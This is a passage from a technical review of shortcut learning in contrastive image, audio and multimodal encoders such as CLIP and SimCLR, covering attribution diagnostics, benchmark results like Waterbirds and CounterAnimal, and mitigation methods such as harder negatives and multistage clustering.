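Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used a method called BiLRP for this. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's unintended signals. BiLRP first works backwards through the network, dividing the value of each unit among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. This splits each output $f_k(x)$ into amounts $r_{jk}$ for the parts $j$ of image $x$, and does the same for the second image, $x'$. The pair made up of part $j$ of one image and part $j'$ of the other then contributes

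$$R_{jj'}=\sum_k r_{jk}\,r'_{j'k}.$$

Suppose one output is 3 for the first image, with 2 from a logo and 1 from a truck, and 4 for the second, with 3 from the logo and 1 from the truck. This output adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the similarity. The two logos contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and the two trucks only 1 × 1 = 1. The remaining 5 comes from pairing the logo in each image with the truck in the other.

The team first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They trained a classifier on its features to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from an older hospital collection with no COVID-19 cases and a newer public collection that included images with and without COVID-19. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the newer collection, where the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 images without COVID-19 (40%). BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP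 rated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar largely because both had text-like annotations.

The labelled data probably contributed to the false alarms. Every positive X-ray in the classifier's training set came from the newer collection, and 94% of the negatives came from the older one. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising which collection an X-ray came from, and the annotations may have helped it do so.

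The researchers next examined CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which trains on matching views without negatives. All three used a ResNet-50, as did a comparison model trained with labels. The researchers trained linear classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the picture, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks themselves. In the fish pictures, all three responded to the people holding the fish.

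To check these findings, Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every truck picture. In a separate test, they kept only the fish pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
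| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo result is convincing. CLIP lost 4.5 points while the other models lost almost nothing, and removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text brought CLIP back to 85.0%. The fish result is weaker, because the model trained with labels also lost 2.0 points. Pictures with people may be harder for all the models, though the model trained with labels may also have learned to use the people. Compared with that model, Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more, SimCLR 1.6 more and CLIP only 0.7 more.

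Without such checks, an attribution map can mislead. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with labels, some on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated the class. They scored attribution maps by their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. When models estimated bone age from hand X-rays and the cue was a tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on models that used the tag. The same methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on models that didn't, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that a model uses it.

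The methods also did poorly with the blurred background. Length, image quality and room echo are like blur in that none of them is confined to one part of the input. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test BiLRP or contrastive encoders, but the same problems may well affect them too.

### A worked diagnosis

This example and its numbers are invented. A company trains an encoder to match customers' questions with its staff's replies. For each question, the model has to pick the right reply from a set of 100, the other 99 of which were sent to other customers. It succeeds 62% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Long questions tend to get long replies, and an engineer notices that the model's wrong choices are often about as long as the right ones.

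The engineer starts with two baselines that use only length. Choosing by reply length alone, ignoring the question, gives 1% accuracy, as expected when every negative is the right reply to another question. Choosing the reply whose length is most typical for a question of that length gives 6%. Length is therefore a usable cue, but it is far too weak to explain the model's 62%.

She then replaces the negatives with replies of almost the same length as the right one, and the model's accuracy drops to 38%. Keyword search, which she set up to ignore length, falls from 45% to 41% on the same sets. Replies of similar length are apparently a little harder to tell apart by content, but this probably explains only a small part of the model's 24-point drop.

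The readouts are less helpful. A linear classifier sorts reply vectors into ten length bands with 81% accuracy when the encoder is trained and 74% when it is untrained. For the reply's topic, accuracy is 58% with the trained encoder, 31% with the untrained one and 83% with a network trained on topic labels. The trained encoder has learned a fair amount about topics and could have learned more, but these results don't establish that length is the reason it didn't.

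For a conflict test, the staff rewrite 500 correct replies to a length that is unusual for the question, without changing the advice. They also write two versions of a wrong reply to each question, one of typical length and one that matches the correct reply's unusual length. The model prefers the wrong reply in 41% of cases when its length is typical, and in 12% when it isn't. Since both versions of the wrong reply give the same advice, the 29-point difference is mostly due to length.

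To test whether the model matches questions and replies by length, the engineer adds polite filler to short replies. The filler raises their similarity to long questions and lowers it to short ones. If the polite wording itself raised similarity, it would do so in both cases. A map of which words contribute to the similarity isn't much use here, because a reply's length depends on all its words.

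She can now say that the model uses both content and length, and that it sometimes follows length when the two conflict. To find out whether length has kept the encoder from learning topics, she has to retrain it. She trains several copies with length-matched negatives and several with random ones. Topic accuracy averages 69% in the first group and 58% in the second, and copies within each group differ by only about one point, so the length cue was keeping the encoder from learning some topic information.

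Whether length counts as a shortcut still depends on how the model is used. Length may be acceptable evidence when the model suggests replies for the same help desk. But if the company uses the model to search its manuals, where passage length is unrelated to question length, the model will often return the wrong passage.

### Looking for unsuspected cues

The engineer found the problem because she had thought to check length. If the model had been matching replies by the signature of the employee who wrote them, the length tests would have missed it. For baselines, matched negatives, readouts and conflict tests, the tester has to choose a cue first. Attribution covers the whole input, so it doesn't require this, but someone still has to recognise that a highlighted part is a problem.

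Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants with no warning about possible cues gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three explanation methods. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants with a warning, only those using a method that tests for a named concept gave a median below 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanation methods differently and concludes that some may detect unknown cues after all.

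Another approach is to search the data for shortcuts before training. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* describes a tool for this from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. A search can find cues that a model might learn, but the model still has to be tested to see whether it has learned them.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, search the model instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, which rewrites each of its internal image vectors as a combination of at most 64 components out of 30,000. Many of these components respond to something a person can name. For an image and a text with similarity $y$, the relevance of component $j$, whose activation is $a_j$, is the change in $y$ when the component is switched off:

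$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

The method flags highly relevant components whose most typical images don't fit the text, such as a component that responds to lawns when the text is "a dog". Dreyer and colleagues found hundreds of surprising components in several CLIP models, linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns, text in images and peculiarities of the data. They also found that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were more vulnerable to spurious cues than direct comparison with text, which is another reason to be careful with readouts.

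Like BiLRP, this method doesn't require anyone to name the cue first. It also flags suspicious components automatically, so nobody has to search through maps of individual images. It still needs a list of expected labels, and a person has to judge whether a flagged component is a shortcut or a sensible association. It can miss cues that don't form their own component or that are rare in the autoencoder's training images, which came from ImageNet.

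*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses other AI models to describe what a classifier responds to. The method silences short stretches of a recording to find the ones that affect the classifier's decision most. Six audio-language models describe those stretches, and a language model looks for ideas that recur across 30 recordings of a class. An idea counts only if it is found in the descriptions from at least three audio-language models.

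Five classifiers were trained on data in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four learned the shortcut, and the method clearly exposed three of these shortcuts without prior information about what they were. For the fourth, trained on birds accompanied by wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". The fifth, trained on dogs with a clock ticking in the background, had not learned to use the clock, and the method did not report one. Some descriptions were wrong, such as an "explosion" in recordings of applause, so a person has to listen to the recordings before accepting a result.

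These classifiers were trained with labels on top of a frozen encoder, and four learned shortcuts are a small sample. The same procedure could in principle work for a contrastive model, using a pair's similarity instead of the class score. It would probably still miss room echo or microphone sound, which speaker-recognition models can use to match segments, because silencing one stretch of a recording leaves them in the rest.

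## Effects on the learned features and their later use

An encoder that has learned a shortcut may lack the feature its users need. It may also represent the feature too weakly for it to be reliable, or alongside a much stronger cue. Users can often deal with a strong cue by training a new classifier on the frozen encoder, which takes little compute. If the feature is missing, they have to retrain the encoder.

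### Three kinds of damage

An encoder for photographs of dogs and cats might output two numbers. The first is 3 for an outdoor background and −3 for an indoor one, and the second is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The second number identifies the animal perfectly, but the background has a larger effect on the dot product between two images. Two dogs with different backgrounds have a dot product of 1 − 9 = −8, while a dog and a cat with the same background have −1 + 9 = 8. A search by dot product for pictures similar to an outdoor dog would therefore return outdoor cats ahead of indoor dogs.

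A new linear classifier can fix this completely by ignoring the background number, but only if its labelled examples include both animals on both backgrounds. If all the dogs are outdoors and all the cats indoors, the classifier with the widest margin gives the background three times the weight of the animal. An indoor dog then scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the classifier labels it a cat. In *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) warn that this can happen however good the encoder is, because the new classifier will rely more on simple features if they are more common or more predictive in its training data.

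Suppose the animal number also varies for unrelated reasons, such as lighting, with a standard deviation of 4. The animal feature is still present but weak, because a classifier using this number would be right only about 60% of the time, however much labelled data it had. A small number alone doesn't make a feature weak, since without the extra variation a classifier could give it a larger weight.

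If the encoder outputs only the background number, its output does not record the animal. A dog and a cat with the same background get the same vector, so telling them apart requires retraining the encoder or adding another one that records the animal.

A linear readout can help to tell these cases apart if the cue and the class are unrelated in its training data. High accuracy means that the feature was present but the cue outweighed it. Accuracy slightly above chance suggests a weak feature, and accuracy at chance suggests an absent one, although the feature may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

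### Accuracy on the worst group

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, ran this kind of readout on encoders trained on images with a built-in correlation. They grouped the test images by class and cue. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so waterbirds over land are a rare group. An encoder's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

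They trained each encoder from random weights, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier on a balanced set of labelled images. Most of their experiments used SimSiam, which compares matching views without negatives, but they also tested SimCLR. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet instead of the collection.

| Collection (class, cue) | SimCLR, average | SimCLR, worst group | SimSiam, worst group | Trained with labels, worst group | SimCLR from ImageNet, worst group |
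|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, gender) | 82.1 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Coloured MNIST (digit, colour) | 82.5 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 85.5 |
| MetaShift (cat or dog, indoors or outdoors) | 55.1 | 45.5 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 79.7 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 (object, line colour) | 69.3 | 36.5 | 43.4 | 79.6 | – |
| Waterbirds (bird type, background) | 47.5 | 43.8 | 48.3 | 41.1 | 78.8 |

With the balanced classifier, SimCLR's accuracy on its worst group in Spurious CIFAR-10 was still 33 points below its average. The classifier should have closed this gap if the cue had only outweighed the class in the learned features. The encoder must therefore represent the objects in that group weakly, or in a form the classifier couldn't use.

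MetaShift and Waterbirds are less informative about groups, because SimCLR's average accuracy on these two-class datasets was close to chance. The MetaShift encoder learned almost nothing usable about cats and dogs, although the images contained enough information for an encoder trained with labels to average 89.8%. On Waterbirds, even the encoder trained with labels averaged only 67.9%, so the dataset may be too small or too difficult for training from random weights.

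The ImageNet encoder did far better on both, scoring about 35 points higher on the worst group. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from what the other encoders could learn from these datasets. Hamidieh and colleagues note that ImageNet is similar to some of them, which makes this a favourable case for broad pretraining.

They also give a simple model of how a cue becomes the stronger feature, even when every group is equally common. Augmentation can make images from different groups look alike. A tight crop of a waterbird on land, for instance, could almost as easily have come from a landbird on land. With two classes and two values of the cue, let $r$ be the strength of the link between images in the same group, $s$ between images that share only the cue, $c$ between images that share only the class, and $o$ between images that share neither. With the spectral contrastive loss, the best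 encoder records the cue and the class as separate numbers, with sizes proportional to

$$\sqrt{r+s-c-o}\quad\text{for the cue and}\quad\sqrt{r+c-s-o}\quad\text{for the class}.$$

The cue is larger when $s>c$, meaning that augmentation blurs the class more than it blurs the cue. In that case, if the output can represent only one of the two, the encoder drops the class.

To test whether $s>c$ on real images, the team augmented the test images and measured how often linear classifiers confused two groups. On Waterbirds, the classifiers confused the two bird types on the same background 25.3% of the time, and the two backgrounds behind the same bird type 11.2% of the time. The difference was in the same direction on the other three datasets they measured, though it was small on MetaShift (16.3% against 13.6%).

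Hamidieh and colleagues conclude from the model that a linear classifier will rely on the cue even when the groups are balanced. This doesn't follow if the classifier's own training data are also balanced, because the number that represents the class then separates the classes perfectly. The model can explain why a cue outweighs a feature, or why the feature is missing from an output with few dimensions, but it can't explain why features were weak in the experiments.

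Correcting the imbalance before pretraining didn't reliably help either. Repeating images from rare groups until all groups were the same size raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by about 19 points on Spurious CIFAR-10. Repeating a few images adds no variety, which may explain part of the drop.

### Backgrounds in CLIP

CLIP can classify a photograph without training a new classifier, by comparing it with the phrase "A photo of" followed by each class name. Any cue that outweighs the object in this comparison directly affects the prediction. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset to test how much backgrounds affect CLIP's predictions. They took wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 animals, they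 kept photographs with the background on which one CLIP model was most accurate ("easy") and the background on which it was least accurate ("hard"), which gave 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The CLIP model used to choose the backgrounds recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. Its accuracy over all animals was 67.1% on the easy photographs and 37.0% on the hard ones. Part of that gap comes from using this model to choose the backgrounds, but 20 other CLIP models also did worse on the hard photographs, by 9 to 24 percentage points.

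Networks trained on ImageNet labels lost less accuracy than CLIP on the hard photographs. But Wang and colleagues had chosen photographs on which a CLIP model already performed poorly, so the result doesn't establish that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than those networks do. They made this choice because earlier tests were built around the weaknesses of ImageNet models and may have made CLIP look too robust.

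CLIP's accuracy on flamingos fell from 79.7% on water to 55.5% against the sky, and on vultures from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. These photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying and a vulture in a tree is perched, so posture could explain some of the loss. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly argues that a drop in accuracy doesn't have to come from the background, so it tests 18 CLIP variants on a new dataset with controlled changes.

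The Waterbirds dataset tests the effect of backgrounds by showing the same birds on different ones. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water but 70.1% over land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. Backgrounds clearly affect CLIP's answers, though in this test it still correctly classified most birds shown on mismatched backgrounds.

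### Whether CLIP can be repaired without retraining

Much of the damage in CLIP seems to occur because the shortcut cue outweighs a feature the model has still learned. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that CLIP, choosing between spiders and crabs, correctly classified only about 42% of photos of spiders on a beach. The paper argues that CLIP has nonetheless learned the features that identify a spider, but relies on the beach background unless something prevents it.

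Removing the background tests this claim. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut objects out with a segmentation model and gave each one to an unchanged encoder. This raised accuracy on every benchmark they tried, including CounterAnimal, and brought it close to 100% on Waterbirds. An encoder that had lost the birds' features couldn't classify them this accurately. However, one of their methods for choosing which object to classify picks the cut-out that looks most like the correct class, which requires knowing the answer and inflates the score. They use this method to measure what the encoder contains and don't propose it for practical use.

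Researchers can also edit the encoder. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the last four layers of a CLIP model into 4,096 components and has a language model rate how closely each component relates to backgrounds or locations, based on a description of it. Switching off the highly rated components is meant to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds without further training.

The more common repair is to train a new classifier, and how much this helps depends on the training labels. In Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, a balanced linear classifier on a CLIP encoder reached 81.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 70.1% in the test that used text alone. The two tests may have used different versions of CLIP, so the improvement is only suggestive. But *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that training a linear classifier on ImageNet labels made CLIP considerably less robust to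 the loss of familiar cues. ImageNet has its own correlations, which the classifier can learn even though the encoder hasn't changed.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests for this risk. A new classifier is trained on the encoder's features to distinguish two similar animals from CounterAnimal, each shown on only one background, and is then tested mainly on images with the backgrounds swapped. An encoder that scores well must either hardly represent the background or represent the animal much more strongly than the background. A low score is harder to interpret, because the same encoder might do well if the training labels were balanced across backgrounds.

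### Visual errors in multimodal language models

Many language models that accept pictures use CLIP's image encoder to process them. The language model receives only the encoder's output, so it can't recover details that the encoder has dropped. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues collected pairs of visibly different pictures to which CLIP gives almost the same vector. They then asked multimodal models simple questions whose correct answers differed between the two pictures. The models often gave the same answer for both.

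Similar vectors can still encode the difference between two images, though weakly. Further training could in principle enable the language model to use this weak signal, and some multimodal models also receive more detailed outputs from the encoder than the single vector that CLIP compares with text. A wrong answer may also come from the language model, which can rely on what is usually true of such scenes. Wang and colleagues cite other work in which images that CLIP matches to the wrong text cause hallucinations in these larger models.

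### Cells and tissue

In medicine, the feature that matters is often subtle. Farndale and colleagues trained encoders on tissue images in which each channel shows the location of one protein. These images can have many more than the usual three channels. A few proteins vary strongly between cells, and others vary only slightly. Encoders trained with SimCLR and VICReg, a method without negatives, reached 88 to 90% accuracy on broad cell types but only 55 to 57% on subtypes of T cells, which differ in the proteins that vary slightly.

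The faint channels contained the missing information. When the team divided each encoder's output into sections and trained each section to match a different channel, accuracy on T cells rose to between 81 and 85%, and accuracy on broad cell types stayed about the same. The original encoders' low scores were therefore not due to poor images, but it is unclear from those scores whether the T-cell features were weak or absent.

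A simpler experiment in the same paper does suggest a weak feature. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with 0 always beside a car and 1 always beside a truck. The team then scrambled the digits so that only the photographs could identify the class. Accuracy with the encoder was then 64%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on the photographs alone and 50% for guessing. The encoder's improvement over chance was thus roughly 60% of that model's.

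Hospitals stain and prepare slides differently, which leaves hospital-specific traces in medical images. Farndale and colleagues also tested encoders on Camelyon, where the task is to detect cancer in tissue from a hospital not in the training set. Accuracy was 83.5% with SimCLR and 68.2% with VICReg. These figures alone don't show that either encoder had learned to recognise hospitals.

The evidence from leukaemia is much weaker. Wu and colleagues trained encoders on white blood cells, then adapted them to distinguish acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a dangerous subtype, from other acute myeloid leukaemias. SimCLR's features identified ordinary cell types with 98.5% accuracy, but the adapted model classified only 16 of 24 patients correctly, compared with 18 for their proposed method, Fisher Contrastive Learning.

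With so few patients, the uncertainty interval around SimCLR's 67% accuracy is roughly 47 to 82%, so a difference of two patients could easily be chance. SimSiam, Bootstrap Your Own Latent and DINO, which all train without negatives, also classified 16 patients correctly. The low accuracy could be explained by either the second stage's small sample of 82 patients or its labelling, which gave every cell its patient's diagnosis whether or not the cell looked abnormal. The team also retrained the encoders in that stage instead of freezing them, so the scores are weak evidence of which features pretraining had suppressed.

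### Other training objectives

Several of these results make it hard to attribute shortcut learning to the negatives. SimSiam's worst-group accuracy was higher than SimCLR's on three of Hamidieh and colleagues' datasets and lower on two. VICReg missed the T-cell subtypes, as did SimCLR. All three methods reward agreement between two views of the same image, and a cue that survives augmentation can provide that agreement whether or not the method uses negatives.

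Labels don't prevent shortcuts either. *Spuriosity Rankings* compared 89 models and measured how much their accuracy on each class depended on the usual spurious cues. Between pairs of models, these per-class results had an average correlation of 0.69. Whether models use a shortcut for a class therefore seems to depend more on the pictures of that class than on how the model was built. But these models all had to recognise the same classes, which would make them more alike than encoders in general.

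*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the objective can make a difference. Its experiments all used labels. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns the probability of the input given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. The researchers trained both kinds from scratch and tested them on familiar data and on harder data (the worst group, a new setting, or both). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

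| Benchmark | Ordinary, familiar data | Ordinary, harder data | Generative, familiar data | Generative, harder data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (new hospital) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic text) | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

An ordinary classifier that can already predict the label from the background gets little training signal to learn about the bird, just as it learns little about a weak cue when a strong one is present. A generative classifier still has to model the whole image. On CivilComments, the ordinary model's gradient on typical examples soon fell towards zero, while the generative model's stayed high throughout training.

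Training a classifier to predict the input text as well as the label did not improve its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. With the added task, which was not conditioned on the label, accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for an ordinary classifier of the same design and 61.4% for a generative classifier. This suggests that the generative classifier's advantage comes from how it uses the label, though this was a single experiment on text. A contrastive encoder, like an ordinary classifier, only has to separate the right answer from the wrong ones, so the result doesn't support the idea that modelling the input as well would help it.

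Generative classifiers can also do worse than ordinary ones. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the generative classifier made almost no use of the shortcut when the true feature was a very consistent sign of the class. When they made the true feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and harder data.

Training encoders to reconstruct their input also has mixed effects. The autoencoder in the RandBit experiment coped well with random bits because they didn't help it redraw the digit. But Farndale and colleagues point out that reconstruction makes encoders store exact positions and colours, which generally makes their features less useful for later tasks.

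### The case that the harm is limited

Every encoder has to discard some information, and its designers usually want it to. Augmentations that remove fine detail also stop the encoder from storing noise. Farndale and colleagues, who aimed to recover subtle features, acknowledge that an encoder can't learn all of them and that many would be mostly noise.

Contrastive encoders trained on large, varied collections also do well on several of the tests above. With a balanced linear classifier, CLIP's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 87.2%, compared with 79.4% for an encoder trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP also did better than the label-trained encoder on Coloured MNIST, matched it on MetaShift and scored about three points lower on Waterbirds. SimCLR trained on ImageNet matched CLIP on CelebA but did a little worse than the label-trained encoder on MetaShift and Waterbirds. These results give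 no reason to expect that contrastive training generally leads to more shortcuts than training on labels.

Larger models help too. Dreyer and colleagues found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at distinguishing real members of a class from pictures that only contain something associated with it. On CounterAnimal, the gap between easy and hard photographs shrank from 20.0 points for a fairly small CLIP model to 10.6 for the largest one trained on the same two billion pairs. Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion pairs of the same kind narrowed the small model's gap by less than a point, while a more carefully filtered collection of two billion narrowed it to 14.4.

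The shrinking gap makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the bigger models make fewer mistakes of every kind. The small model's error rate was 26.8% on easy photographs and 46.8% on hard ones, which is 1.7 times as high. The largest model's rates were 12.4% and 23.0%, a ratio of 1.9. The largest model is still much better at identifying animals in unusual places, but those places account for at least as large a share of its mistakes as of the small model's.

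## Methods that reduce shortcut learning

Larger encoders and better-filtered data reduce the damage from shortcuts but don't eliminate it. If an encoder never learned to represent a feature, only further training can add it. People fitting densities can change the noise, for example by telescoping. Encoder designers can change the views, the negatives or the loss, or give the encoder a second task that the easy cue can't solve. These methods differ most in how much the designer has to know beforehand.

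### Changing what the views share

Random recolouring helps because it removes colour from what two crops have in common. Tian, Sun and colleagues turned this idea into a general rule, the InfoMin principle, in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020). Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two views of an image $x$, and let $y$ be whatever a later user wants to predict. Good views then solve

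$$\min\; I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y).$$

The views should share as little information as possible, as long as each still holds everything in the image that helps to predict $y$.

Suppose two crops share 12 bits of information about shape and 15 about colour. With SimCLR's largest batch, matching by colour alone removes about 97% of the loss, so learning shape as well can reduce it only slightly further. Recolouring the crops removes the 15 bits, and the encoder can then match them only by shape. But if the designer also shrinks the crops until they share only 3 bits about shape, the loss rewards the encoder for learning only those 3 bits. The best amount of shared information is between these two extremes.

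The condition contains $y$, so applying the principle requires deciding what the encoder is for. Bleeker and colleagues note that the best views depend on the task. Xiao and colleagues examined the harm from a bad choice of views in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2021). In *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that some augmentations can destroy the information about a feature and so hinder the encoder from learning it. For example, training with random left-right flips rewards an encoder for giving a rabbit that faces left the same vector as one that faces right.

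The principle also requires each view to hold all the relevant information, which captions rarely do. Bleeker and colleagues give an example in which one caption of an image mentions boats and a red car, and another mentions boats and a car on a street. They prove that if the image's vector holds only what the image shares with one caption, it lacks what the other caption adds. They conclude that InfoNCE never learns all the relevant information in this setting.

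That conclusion is too strong, because the proof assumes that the encoder discards whatever the current caption leaves out. InfoNCE has no explicit penalty for extra information, as the paper acknowledges. Training also pairs the picture with each of its captions in turn, which somewhat favors encoding both the red paint and the street.

If designers don't know which cue a network is using as a shortcut, they can train a second network to find it. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020), Minderer, Bachem and colleagues trained an image-to-image network to make small changes to each picture that worsen the main network's performance, so that the main network has to use other cues. They tested this on tasks such as recognising rotations and solving jigsaws, not on contrastive training.

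Robinson and colleagues describe this as a way to avoid pixel-level shortcuts, and note that changing the input adversarially takes a lot of computation. In their tests, a contrastive method that did so used twice as much memory as their own method and took six times as long per epoch.

Feature Dropout, by Tamkin and others, applies a similar idea to contrastive training by altering the input to break the features the encoder currently uses. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-MNIST, whose images combine the three colour channels of a CIFAR-10 photograph with a fourth channel that holds an unrelated handwritten digit. Feature Dropout raised readout accuracy on the photographed objects from 29% with SimCLR to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the digits from 98% to 86%.

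On Trifeature, the dataset of coloured shapes, Feature Dropout lowered the scores for shape (from 81% to 75%), texture (from 99% to 73%) and colour (from 100% to 78%). A method that targets every feature in use, whether or not it is a shortcut, will damage useful features too.

### Lower temperatures and harder negatives

Designers can also put more weight on hard negatives without changing the views, either by lowering the temperature or by sampling hard negatives more often. In the sampling method, a parameter sets how strongly hard negatives are favoured.

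When Robinson and colleagues tried both methods on Trifeature, harder matching improved the readout of shape and texture but worsened the readout of colour. On STL-digits, it improved the readout of objects but worsened the readout of digits. Proposition 2 describes the extreme case of this trade-off, in which the negatives always share the anchor's colour and the best encoder suppresses colour.

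Encoders don't always lose an easy feature. Robinson and colleagues note that colour readout was particularly noisy in their Trifeature experiments, and Zhang and colleagues found no loss of colour across the temperatures they tried. The table shows readout accuracy in per cent for their SimCLR encoders.

| Feature | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.25 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 66 | 81 | 44 |
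| Trifeature, texture | 91 | 99 | 92 |
| Trifeature, colour | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA, smiling or not | 75 | 63 | 63 |
| CIFAR-MNIST, object | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-MNIST, digit | 98 | 99 | 99 |

Accuracy for shape was best at the middle temperature, while accuracy for smiles and CIFAR objects was best at the lowest. A designer therefore has to find a good temperature by trial, and needs labels for the features that matter to recognise it. Even with the best of these settings, accuracy on the CIFAR objects was 29%, compared with 10% for guessing.

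Varying the temperature during training, which might combine the benefits of high and low values, gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested a schedule originally designed for data with many rare classes. Shape accuracy was 93%, higher than at any fixed temperature in the table, but accuracy on hair colour in CelebA dropped from 84% to 62%, and accuracy on the CIFAR objects stayed at chance.

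Hard negatives also make false negatives more harmful. A false negative is an example treated as a negative although it belongs with the anchor, such as a photograph of another dog when the anchor shows a dog. Deng and Yang (2025) point out in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* that SimCLR's loss can push images of the same class apart in this way.

Suppose an anchor has 100 negatives. Ten show the same kind of animal as the anchor and have a similarity of 0.7 to it, and the other 90 have a similarity of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the ten account for 23% of the weight on negatives. At 0.1 they account for 94%, so training mostly pushes the anchor away from images of the same kind of animal. This may teach the encoder to distinguish one dog from another, but it works against grouping dogs together.

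### Negatives from the same cluster

In multistage contrastive learning, Zhang and colleagues choose hard negatives without giving up features the encoder has already learned. They first train an encoder as usual and cluster its output vectors. If the encoder has learned mostly colour, each cluster will hold images of similar colour. They then train another encoder, drawing each anchor's negatives only from the anchor's own cluster. Colour no longer helps much to reject these negatives, so the new encoder has to learn other features.

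Each later stage repeats this, taking its negatives from images that fell into the same cluster as the anchor at every earlier stage. By Proposition 2, a later encoder may well lose colour, but that does no harm because the final representation concatenates the vectors from all stages.

The number of stages is limited because the groups keep getting smaller. With $K$ clusters per stage, $N$ rounds of clustering can produce $K^N$ groups, and each group needs enough images to fill a batch. For $M$ images and a batch size of $b$, this requires

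$$K^N\le \frac{M}{b}.$$

A dataset of 12 million images can fill about 1,460 groups of 8,192 images, the batch size. Three rounds with ten clusters give 1,000 groups, and a fourth round would give 10,000.

Using few clusters allows more rounds but removes less of the cue each time. With two clusters per stage on CIFAR-MNIST, the digits continued to suppress the photographs' features through stage 4. At stage 5 the encoder suddenly switched to the photographs and became worse at the digits. A split into two clusters can remove at most one bit of a cue, which may explain why the switch took so long. With five or ten clusters, the encoder learned the photographs' features much sooner.

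On CIFAR-MNIST, three stages raised accuracy on the objects from 29% to 87% and kept accuracy on the digits at 99%. On Trifeature, accuracy on shape rose from 81% to 100%, with no loss of accuracy on colour or texture. Part of the gain could come from the method's use of three times as many outputs and three times as much training as the SimCLR baseline. The sudden switch at stage 5 is better evidence for the method, because it appeared in a single encoder before Zhang and colleagues joined the vectors.

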